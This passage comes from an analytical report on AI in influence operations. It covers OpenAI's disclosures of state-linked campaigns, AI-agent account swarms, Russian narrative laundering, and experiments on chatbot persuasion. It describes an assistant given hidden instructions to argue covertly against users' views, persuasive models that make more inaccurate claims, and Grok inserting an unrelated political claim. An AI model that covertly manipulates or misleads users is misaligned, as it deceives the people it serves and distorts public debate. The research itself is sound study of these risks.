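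Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) in May 2024, when the company published an early report on these operations, that AI helped operators produce more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution. He said they would struggle without a credible way to put the content in front of people.

### Measuring how far an operation gets

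Nimmo designed the Breakout Scale for this purpose in 2020, when he worked outside the company. It sorts operations into six categories by where their messages end up.

| Category | How far the operation's messages have travelled |
|---|---|
| One | They stay within one community on one platform |
| Two | They spread to other communities on one platform, or appear on several platforms without spreading on any |
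| Three | They spread to other communities on several platforms |
| Four | News outlets outside social media repeat them |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify them |
| Six | They lead to a change of policy or other concrete action, or carry a call for violence |

Much of the scale's appeal is that investigators can apply it without a platform's private data. But it ranks operations by the kind of people who repeat a message, not by how many people see or believe it. One angry reply from a member of parliament can put an operation in Category Five, while a fake video with ten million views on a single platform may stay in Category Two.

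OpenAI has applied the scale to accounts it banned from ChatGPT. Its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, described two campaigns that probably originated in China. In the first, staff at what was probably a private technology company working for provincial governments posed as Americans and complained that data centres were pushing up household electricity bills. They had ChatGPT write short comments and draw comic strips about a power grid operator's auctions, then posted them on X with links to real news stories. OpenAI found no evidence of "meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own activity.

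The second campaign produced comments and cartoons against American tariffs and technology policy. Accounts in the same network on X falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI put the activity in Category One.

An operation that OpenAI disclosed in August was more elaborate. Russian operators used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts in Israel, whose "sovereignty index" favored Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that of 36 articles checked on the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The institute's own accounts had few subscribers and their posts typically got few views, but associated Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower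 end of Category Three.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes the two operations that got furthest. The company named the Russian one "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented person through whom the operators seem to have controlled the Social Research Center. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

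*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees did much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to invent leaked documents and script fake audio recordings, some of which circulated widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. But they mainly used it to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it.

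Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes the clearest example of how the operation reached the press. The operators said that in May 2026 they sent schools in Lima an email that seemed to come from the regional education authority. It told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories then appeared in Peruvian and Polish newspapers, some with a comment from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

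OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. It also warned that the operators' reports claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. Staff reporting their own success to a superior have an incentive to exaggerate, so the press coverage is better evidence than the reports.

The evidence also pointed to a link with an organisation that reportedly took over Prigozhin's influence operations. If that is right, the successors of the Internet Research Agency had a language model that could have run thousands of fake American accounts, but they chose to hire researchers in Latin America and forge an email instead.

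The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", allows a more direct comparison because the same operators used the same model in two ways. They had ChatGPT polish long English articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States, then pitched them to editors under seven invented names. Nearly 100 articles appeared across roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two.

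| Operation | Main use of AI | How OpenAI rated its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre campaign | Comments and images | No category given; no meaningful breakout |
| Tariff campaign | Comments and cartoons | One |
| Burke Institute | Posts promoting a website | Three, lower end |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Comments | Two |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Polishing articles and pitches | Four |
| Dark Clark | Internal reports, some forgeries | Five |

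The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, at a rate of fewer than seven a month. One competent English writer could have produced that many without AI. The operators probably lacked the English to do so, and they also needed editors who would accept the work. An editor at a small outlet can supply readers who already trust that outlet, which no number of new accounts on X can do. Bot Mutiny reports that, across the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

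Some of the pattern in the table comes from the scale itself, since a campaign that gets into a newspaper is rated at least Category Four however few people read the piece. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has evidence that doesn't depend on the scale. It describes a group of accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar that used ChatGPT to write batches of posts for accounts on X and Telegram. Some posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting accounts was probably among the main causes of the difference and that the use of AI had not been decisive.

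Every post in a batch had the same model, operator and date, so the comparison controls for all three. The operators may have given their best posts to their most popular accounts, which would exaggerate the effect of popularity. But the result agrees with Goel and colleagues' finding that large broadcasts are important on Twitter.

### How far to trust a company on its own product

OpenAI is reporting on the misuse of its own product. It benefits from a finding that AI made little difference to a propaganda campaign, and outsiders can't inspect the chats behind that finding. It had an even stronger interest in the June cases, because the first campaign covertly opposed data centres, which OpenAI needs, and the second targeted OpenAI itself. These interests don't make the findings wrong. In the June report, OpenAI said that the campaigns' operators had drawn on existing public concerns and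 had not shifted opinion, when it could have blamed China for the public's complaints.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI can see only the operations that use its models. An operator who wants to run thousands of accounts without interference has good reason to download an open model, which no company can monitor or switch off. One ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to edit status reports on such an operation. The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on local machines. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the reports suggest that the campaign went ahead without it.

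OpenAI's reports cover operations whose staff were careless enough, or used AI lightly enough, to rely on an American company that bans such operations. The reports are therefore weak evidence about what the most automated campaigns can do.

### Campaigns run by AI agents

The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 New York Times investigation. The Times reported that state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms had built AI agents from open Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political material. American officials told the Times that this was one of the first times agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating their posts.

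The investigation provides much of the evidence of autonomous swarms that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues had looked for but not found. Meta had also reported in August that malicious users were building AI into systems that produce, adapt and distribute content with very little human involvement.

The only campaign with figures for its results did poorly. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run accounts that commented on Israeli politics before an election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, said that only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts IntelEye bought had worked, and that the AI agents' comments had not increased engagement much.

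Sellek also said that the work was defensive research and that his company does not run influence campaigns. Someone accused of manipulating an election has a motive to call the attempt a failure. The ratio of usable to purchased accounts is more informative than his claim of failure, since he had less reason to invent it. If nine out of ten purchased accounts are useless, each working account costs ten times the listed price, and cheaper text does not lower that cost.

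The number of accounts in a campaign is easy to report, but it can be mistaken for the size of the campaign's audience. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) mentions X's takedown of a network of 200,000 accounts, at least a hundred times as many working accounts as IntelEye had. If each account posted once a day to five real people, the network would have had a million exposures a day. If the accounts had no real followers and X's ranking system ignored them, it could have had almost none.

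A large network of accounts without followers can still be useful to its owner. The accounts can like and repost a message until a ranked feed picks it up, or reply beneath popular posts where real people will see the replies. Platforms could use their own view counts to measure whether agents do this well enough to matter, but outsiders mostly cannot. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, examined a claim that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russia's bots. She found that the evidence did not establish this, and that researchers' shrinking access to platform data made such claims harder to check. Claims that a bot network has changed a public debate are hard to check for the same reason.

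In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) argues that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. She also describes uses beyond mass posting. Iranian state propagandists, for example, used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. Better planning might improve an operation's reach in ways that would not show up in a count of AI-written posts.

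### Storm-1516 and changing the subject

All of this assumes that influence operations try to change minds. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who run Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, think that changing minds is often the wrong test of an operation's success. They draw on Storm-1516, the Russian campaign that included DCWeekly. Their work on it is the best evidence that a state operation has recently had a large effect.

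Storm-1516 uses what Linvill and Warren call narrative laundering, which means spreading a false story while concealing its origin. The operators first invent a story and post it online. Then they use influencers, much as a marketing company would, to introduce it to communities that would like it to be true. Finally, real people repeat it without knowing where it came from.

One story from a Russian influence operation was that Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery in New York and got a shop assistant fired. Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian 'narrative laundering'* traces the story to the website of The Nation, a Nigerian newspaper, and to other African news sites, from which it spread on social media.

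The method is at least as old as the Soviet campaign that blamed the United States for AIDS, which began with a planted story in an Indian newspaper and gave Linvill and Warren's (2023) report, *Infektion's Evolution*, its name. They argue that modern tools have made the technique faster and cheaper and allowed more stories. They also contrast it with the approach of the Internet Research Agency, which invested heavily in fake people with a social media following. Storm-1516 mostly spreads its stories through people who already have a following.

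For their new study, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, the Clemson team chose 11 false stories about President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance. Besides the jewellery, he had bought a yacht, a villa in Egypt and the first Bugatti Tourbillon ever sold. Each story had a keyword that people had hardly ever used in connection with Zelenskyy and that nobody could avoid when discussing it. The team could therefore measure a story's prominence on X without collecting the posts themselves, which has become expensive. They needed only two counts:

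share = (posts with both "Zelenskyy" and the keyword) / (posts with "Zelenskyy").

They tracked this share for several weeks before a story appeared, when it was close to zero, and again afterward. They also read a large sample of posts in full to check that the keywords matched the right discussion. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that any marketing company would celebrate such a figure.

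The comparison is unusually convincing evidence that the campaign caused the jump, because nobody was discussing Zelenskyy and Cartier before the Russians invented the connection. That rules out the rival explanations that nearly always exist when a propaganda campaign coincides with a change in opinion. The researchers also tracked the stories from X into Google searches. Searches are better evidence of human interest than posts, since fake accounts can post but a search usually comes from someone curious about the story.

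The 8% figure is harder to interpret. The count includes jokes and rebuttals, as well as posts by the campaign's own accounts and influencers. A person who searches for the yacht may be checking whether the story is false. The 11 stories were well documented, and researchers and journalists write up the stories they notice, so these were probably among the campaign's more successful ones. The average across everything Storm-1516 has tried is likely to be lower.

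The 8% figure also covers only one week per story, which adds up to 11 weeks in a year and a half, or about 14% of the time. If the volume of talk about Zelenskyy was steady and each story disappeared after its week, the 11 stories made up about 1.1% of the conversation over the whole period (0.14 × 8%). Stories that lasted longer would raise this share, but most of the conversation was about other things.

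### Why talk might matter without persuasion

Linvill and Warren argue that Storm-1516 can succeed without changing anyone's mind. Communication scholars have long distinguished persuasion from agenda-setting, a term Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced in 1972. In agenda-setting, the media influence which subjects people consider important rather than what they think about them. An operation that gets people arguing about whether Zelenskyy bought a car has set part of the agenda, even if most of them conclude that he didn't.

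Linvill suggests that this could have consequences because politicians take what people talk about as a sign of what people believe. A legislator who sees the corruption stories everywhere may decide that voters have turned against aid to Ukraine, and vote accordingly, even though the voters' views have not changed. This requires misleading only a few hundred people rather than millions.

The second effect follows from Zaller's account of opinion, since a month of talk about yachts could make corruption come to mind when a pollster asks about military aid. People might become less supportive of aid while still doubting every story. A study like that of Eady and colleagues should detect this effect, because it would appear in survey answers, but would miss the first entirely.

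The Clemson figures measure only what people posted and searched for, so they don't establish either consequence. A survey that asked a new sample about aid every week, before and after each new story, would test the second. The first is harder to test, but researchers could ask legislators' staff to estimate public opinion and compare their estimates with polls. For now, the study is strong evidence that a state campaign can briefly change what people on X discuss, but only suggestive evidence that this changed anything else.

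It does show that an operation with no persuasive effect has not necessarily failed. The campaign has continued. *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes a new round in September, aimed at undermining international confidence that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania can defend themselves and support Ukraine. DFRLab notes that the operation has been publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence, the service behind the stolen emails of 2016.

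AI could help this kind of campaign more than it helps one that relies on persuading readers one at a time. A laundered story needs a plausible document or video and a website to put it on, and models can now produce all of these cheaply. If the operators could launch a story as successful as these 11 every week, they would hold about 8% of the conversation permanently instead of about 1%. But cheap text does not supply the influencers with existing audiences that each story also uses, or keep those audiences interested through dozens of stories about luxury purchases.

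## Chatbot persuasion when people must first be reached

A chatbot that argues with people one at a time can persuade a million people if enough people talk to it, even if none of them influences a friend. It does not need influencers, popular accounts or anyone else to share a post.

Researchers usually pay participants to talk to a persuasive chatbot, so they know much more about the effect of the conversation than about how many people would have one without being paid. A campaign or a foreign government has to find people who will talk to its chatbot and then keep them talking.

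### How persuasive a conversation can be

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. They could stop after two turns without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

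A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points compared with a control group. A conversation with the same model moved them by about 9 points, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The team then looked for what made some models more persuasive than others.

| Change | Extra persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
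| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. That difference had a larger effect than the 3.2-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Tailoring arguments to the individual had the smallest effect.

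Model size matters even less for single messages. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), about 26,000 Americans read messages from 24 models. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and stayed on topic. Many small models can already write coherent messages that stay on topic, so a better model would add little to a campaign that only posts text.

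In conversation, the most persuasive models were the ones that made the most factual claims. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The extra claims were also less reliable. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, probably because a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of good ones. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

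With every method combined, the estimated average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

An operator wouldn't need a leading company's model to get most of this effect. The draft-picking method made a small open model, which can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models are probably more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven recent models shifted attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes.

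Hackenburg and colleagues themselves pointed to a "critical bottleneck". Long conversations full of information persuade best, but nobody knows how many people would have one about politics outside a paid survey.

### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements for a political chatbot to study whether it could reach people. Their paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it, and they measured acceptance first.

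In the first survey experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or posed as a teacher from El Paso called Nicole. A second experiment compared a newer Claude model with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and again neither was consistently more persuasive.

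To measure reception, the team spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements that invited people to talk to the chatbot. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything, or about one in 264 of those reached. With 5 cents of computing for each conversation, the cost was $3.68. If each conversation had the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks in the survey, one extra supporter would cost

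$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74.

Chen and colleagues call this the cost of a vote, although the experiments measured support for a policy and not how anyone voted.

A second round of advertisements offered a $1 gift card and brought in 248 people. Of these, 59% typed nothing, though 168 of the 248 left an email address to collect the gift card. The 102 who typed something cost $2.64 each, or $53 per vote. The cheapest source was Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, at $2.39 per conversation and $48 per vote. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the paper's 2026 journal version gives almost the same range, $48 to $75.

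For comparison, the team estimated that a vote gained through YouTube video advertisements would cost $100. The chatbot seems cheaper per vote, but it is hard to use on a large scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign whose chatbot talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. If 130 million people, about half of American adults, saw the gift card advertisement and responded as people did in the test, about 1.1 million would type at least two messages and the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes.

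At the test's prices, that would cost about $4.2 million. The advertisement without a gift card would bring in about 25,000 votes from the same audience. Even 57,000 votes is less than 0.05% of the people who would have to see the advertisement. The real number could be lower, because the advertisements in the test came from a university, which people tend to trust more than a campaign.

### The discount that decides the comparison

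To reach the $100 figure for video, Chen and colleagues assumed that a video would persuade people less in a real campaign than in a survey, an adjustment they made only for video. Survey participants are told to watch carefully, while people on YouTube may look at something else until the advertisement ends. The team therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's survey effect would remain in a real campaign. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%.

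The team used the lowest answer, 1%, because campaigns often have almost no measurable effect and experts tend to overrate their ability to judge what persuades people. That cut the 5-point effect to 0.05 points. At $50 per 1,000 views, or $0.05 per view, a vote then costs $0.05/0.0005, or $100. They did not cut the chatbot's effect at all, a choice that determines the result and that they list among the study's limitations.

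| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per vote at the full survey effect | At 14% of it | At 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, advertised without payment | $3.68 | $74 | $530 | $7,400 |
| Chatbot, advertised with a $1 gift card | $2.64 | $53 | $380 | $5,300 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $340 | $4,800 |
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | $1 | $7 | $100 |

The published comparison uses the chatbot's cost from the column for the full survey effect but the video's cost from the column for 1%. Within any one column, the video is about 50 to 75 times cheaper because a view costs much less than a conversation.

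Applying the same discount to both would probably understate the chatbot's effect. Someone who types a reply is at least somewhat attentive, so a conversation should lose less of its effect outside a survey than an advertisement does. But at the median expert's 14%, that advantage couldn't make up the difference. A video gains a vote for about $7, and a $3.68 conversation would have to win over about 52 people in every 100 to match it, compared with 5 in the survey. Against the $100 video, the same conversation would have to keep about three-quarters of its survey effect to be cheaper.

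Two other choices affect the estimated cost of winning a vote with video. The figure of $50 for 1,000 views came from political professionals who had bought advertisements during the 2024 election, whereas Google's data suggested $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, a vote would cost $5 to $16 even with the 1% discount. On the other hand, the lasting 5-point effect came from the three-minute video, and few YouTube viewers have to watch an advertisement that long. The team did not follow up with the participants who saw advertisements of normal length.

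Model progress since 2025 changes the comparison less than one might expect. If a new chatbot were twice as persuasive as the one in the survey and lost none of its effect in the real world, the cost per vote would fall from $74 to $37.

### A chatbot people already use

Companies that run popular chatbots don't have to pay to reach people, because users start the conversations. In May 2025, X's Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments, and users noticed almost at once. A company that wanted to change minds could give its chatbot subtler instructions, and the chatbot could spend months trying to persuade users who trusted it.

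Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant that could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, then emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 enrolled. After giving people four weeks to get used to the assistant, the team randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks in August and September 2026.

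In the covert group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the user was already talking about something related, such as jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the assistant without these instructions. At the end, each person in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

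Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy topic. It comes up naturally in everyday questions about work and money, few Americans have firm opinions about it, and neither party is closely associated with it. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The team then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention.

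Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the assistant argued for, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069. This narrowly passed the one-sided test the team had planned in advance, but none of the weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.305 to 0.412.

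Velez and colleagues also treated their question about a payment of $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot proposal. The covert instructions shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

The obvious explanation is that many people never saw the arguments. If that were the whole story, those who did see them should have moved about as far as people in the open conversation. Dividing the average effect by the share exposed gives

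0.034 / 0.6 ≈ 0.06

standard deviations per exposed person, which is a sixth of 0.36. The team's own calculation is slightly more generous. Some mentions of basic income did not argue the side they were supposed to, and the covert instructions raised the share of people who met at least one proper argument by only 51 percentage points. On that basis the effect per person reached was 0.068, with an interval from zero to 0.136.

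Limited exposure cut the effect roughly in half, and the weakness of the arguments cut what was left by about four-fifths, so about a tenth remained (0.51 × 0.068/0.36 ≈ 0.1). An owner who reached every user in the same way would still get only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

Length is probably part of the reason. In the median covert conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences that named it totaled 54 words, while the open chatbot wrote 212 words in all. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims a chatbot makes correlates with how much it persuades people, and a sentence or two can hold few claims. People who received more of these short mentions weren't persuaded more, either. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings. The third of people predicted to give the most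 openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third predicted to give the fewest had 0.78, but the two groups' attitudes moved by about the same amount.

Timing explains some of the gap too. The team measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, but people in the covert group could have seen their last argument weeks earlier. If the effect of the open conversation faded as quickly as in the British experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, which is about four times the covert effect rather than ten. In an unplanned analysis, people whose conversations had given the assistant a chance to argue its case in the final 24 hours showed an effect of 0.14 per person reached, although these people may differ from the rest. The team had planned to survey everyone again four weeks later but dropped this when the first result was so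 small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

The experiment also offers some evidence about the discount missing from the cost comparison. Before the launch, Velez and colleagues tested their two models on 1,000 people from Prolific in open conversations about basic income. The effects were 0.56 standard deviations for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 5. Voters recruited by email moved by 0.36 in a similar conversation, or about 45% to 65% as much. The two tests weren't identical, but if the same proportional loss applied to the people who answered the Facebook advertisements, the cost per vote would rise from $74 to between about $115 and $170. The loss could be larger in a real campaign, because the voters in this experiment were still paid and presented with the conversation.

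### What a determined owner could do

Even with these restrained instructions, users in the covert group were more likely than users of the normal assistant to call their assistant biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, and the covert group did not use the assistant detectably less during the experiment. A company that pushed harder would presumably lose more goodwill, and outsiders could catch it by asking its chatbot the same questions every week and comparing the answers.

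Few conversations offer an opening for electoral politics. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, six weeks before the midterm elections. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. On the experimental assistant, 0.04% of queries were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration, compared with 4.5% about everyday money and work. Covert arguments about abortion would therefore have had far fewer natural openings than arguments about basic income, and users would have held firmer opinions on the subject.

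Other features of the experiment could have led it to underestimate the effect. The team changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to persuade. Users had used the assistant for a month rather than years, and had been told that they might encounter persuasive material. But the team also paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, which could have inflated the effect by creating openings for persuasion that ordinary use might not. Participants were also more Democratic and more likely to vote than the average registered voter. The experiment tested only one issue and one set of instructions, so it can't show how these differences balance out.

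A small effect could still matter to an owner who can reach users for free. Among 50 million users, a shift of 1 percentage point is 500,000 people, almost nine times the 57,000 votes that Chen and colleagues calculated for an advertisement shown to half the country. The interval around that 1 point includes zero, and the shift would probably be smaller on an issue that divides the parties. Even so, access to an existing audience matters more than a persuasive model, because an outsider with the same model would have to pay for every conversation.

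### Paying for an audience in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns have mostly used generative AI in paid advertisements, which reach people without their consent. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted $137 million spent by 11 October 2026 on 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 campaign (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the total at $187 million and reported that 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

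One video, from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. More than 70% of the videos carried no notice that they contained AI material. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that such a video might influence viewers even when they recognise it as AI.

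These totals depend on someone spotting the AI. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes its count as an undercount, based on following news reports, searching for advertisements with an AI notice and having the researchers look for AI visuals themselves. The count includes fabricated speeches as well as videos in which AI supplied only a few seconds of stock footage, such as a handshake.

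Whatever the exact figure, most of the money went toward showing the videos. By 29 October, total advertising for the election had passed $7 billion, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026), so the known AI videos accounted for less than 3% of it. Spending on the 220 videos counted in October averaged about $620,000 per video. If AI saved a campaign $50,000 on filming and the campaign spent it all on airtime, the video would get only about 8% more views than the same advertisement made with actors.

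The $7 billion is also a check on estimates of the cost per vote. At $7 each, it would have bought a billion votes, nearly three times the population of the United States. Even at $100 each, it would have bought 70 million. A cost per vote based on one person seeing an advertisement once can't be multiplied across a whole election. The same people see the same advertisement many times (saturation), and the other side's advertisements win many of them back. Some of the money also pays for advertisements that only ask supporters for donations.

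### Taking the advertisements away

The best test of the effects of political advertising on social media comes from the 2020 US presidential election, before campaigns had access to generative AI. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2025), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to remove political ads from some users' feeds for the last six weeks of the campaign, then compared those users with others whose feeds still included the ads. The experiment involved 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram.

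They found no detectable effect on people's political knowledge, polarisation, ratings of the candidates, belief that the election was legitimate, or turnout. The result was the same among Democrats and Republicans separately, which makes it less likely that large effects of Democratic and Republican advertisements cancelled out in the overall result. Most of the presidential advertisements went to the party's own supporters, so each group had mainly lost messages from its own side.

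That targeting probably explains much of the result. A committed Democrat's views have little room to shift after another fundraising appeal from the Democratic candidate, much like those of the strong Republicans who received most of the Internet Research Agency's posts. Advertisements aimed at undecided voters might have done more. An experiment of this size could also miss a shift of a few tenths of a point.

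The users who stopped seeing these advertisements still had television, news coverage and friends' posts about the election. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one more source of political messages on people who already had plenty. An AI-made advertisement in a presidential campaign faces the same competition, but one about a local ballot measure that nobody else is discussing might not.

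## Networks in which some members are AI agents

The experiments on chatbots and advertisements measured how people respond, but some members of a social network may be AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads messages, decides what to do and acts, for example by posting from its own account. If agents accept claims more readily than people do, a message that would have stopped spreading among people could keep spreading through agents.

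### How many contacts an agent needs

Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, compared the two directly. They took a choice experiment that researchers had already run with people and gave the same choices to language models, five of them in the version accepted in 2026. Each question in such an experiment describes something to adopt and how many of the respondent's contacts have adopted it. From many answers, researchers can estimate how attractive the option is by itself, v, and how much weight, w, the respondent gives to the share of contacts who have adopted. In the simplest version, the respondent adopts once v + w × share is above zero, so the threshold is

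share = −v/w.

If v is −1 and w is 4, for example, a quarter of the respondent's contacts must adopt first.

The agents tended to have lower thresholds than the people. Hitz and colleagues plot the thresholds but don't state an average gap, so the best guide to the gap's size is its effect on spread. They ran 155,520 simulations of networks containing both people and agents. When agents made up 20% of the members, the behaviour spread 1.14 times as far in one setting and 2.22 times as far in another.

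Threshold models would predict such different results. In Granovetter's crowd, a single person with a slightly lower threshold can restart a stalled riot. But a behaviour that already reaches 88% of people can't spread more than 1.14 times as far, however readily the agents adopt it.

An agent's threshold also depends heavily on its instructions. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was told how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. The study uses "belief" to mean only this answer. For a plausible temperature, ADOPT became more likely than DECLINE once three peers had accepted the forecast if the prompt called the peers professional meteorologists, but the threshold was 9.4 peers if it called them people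 known for spreading rumours. One peer was enough when the prompt described the agent as trusting and socially attuned, while ten were not enough when it described the agent as highly sceptical.

Banerjee and Moghaddas then connected 30 agents with an average of six contacts each and made about 12% of them believers. On clustered networks, 67% of the agents ended up believing the forecast, compared with 43% on random ones. The gap was smaller with a second model (83% and 65%) and with a claim about commuting times (62% and 48%), but spread was still greater on clustered networks, as in Centola's health forum.

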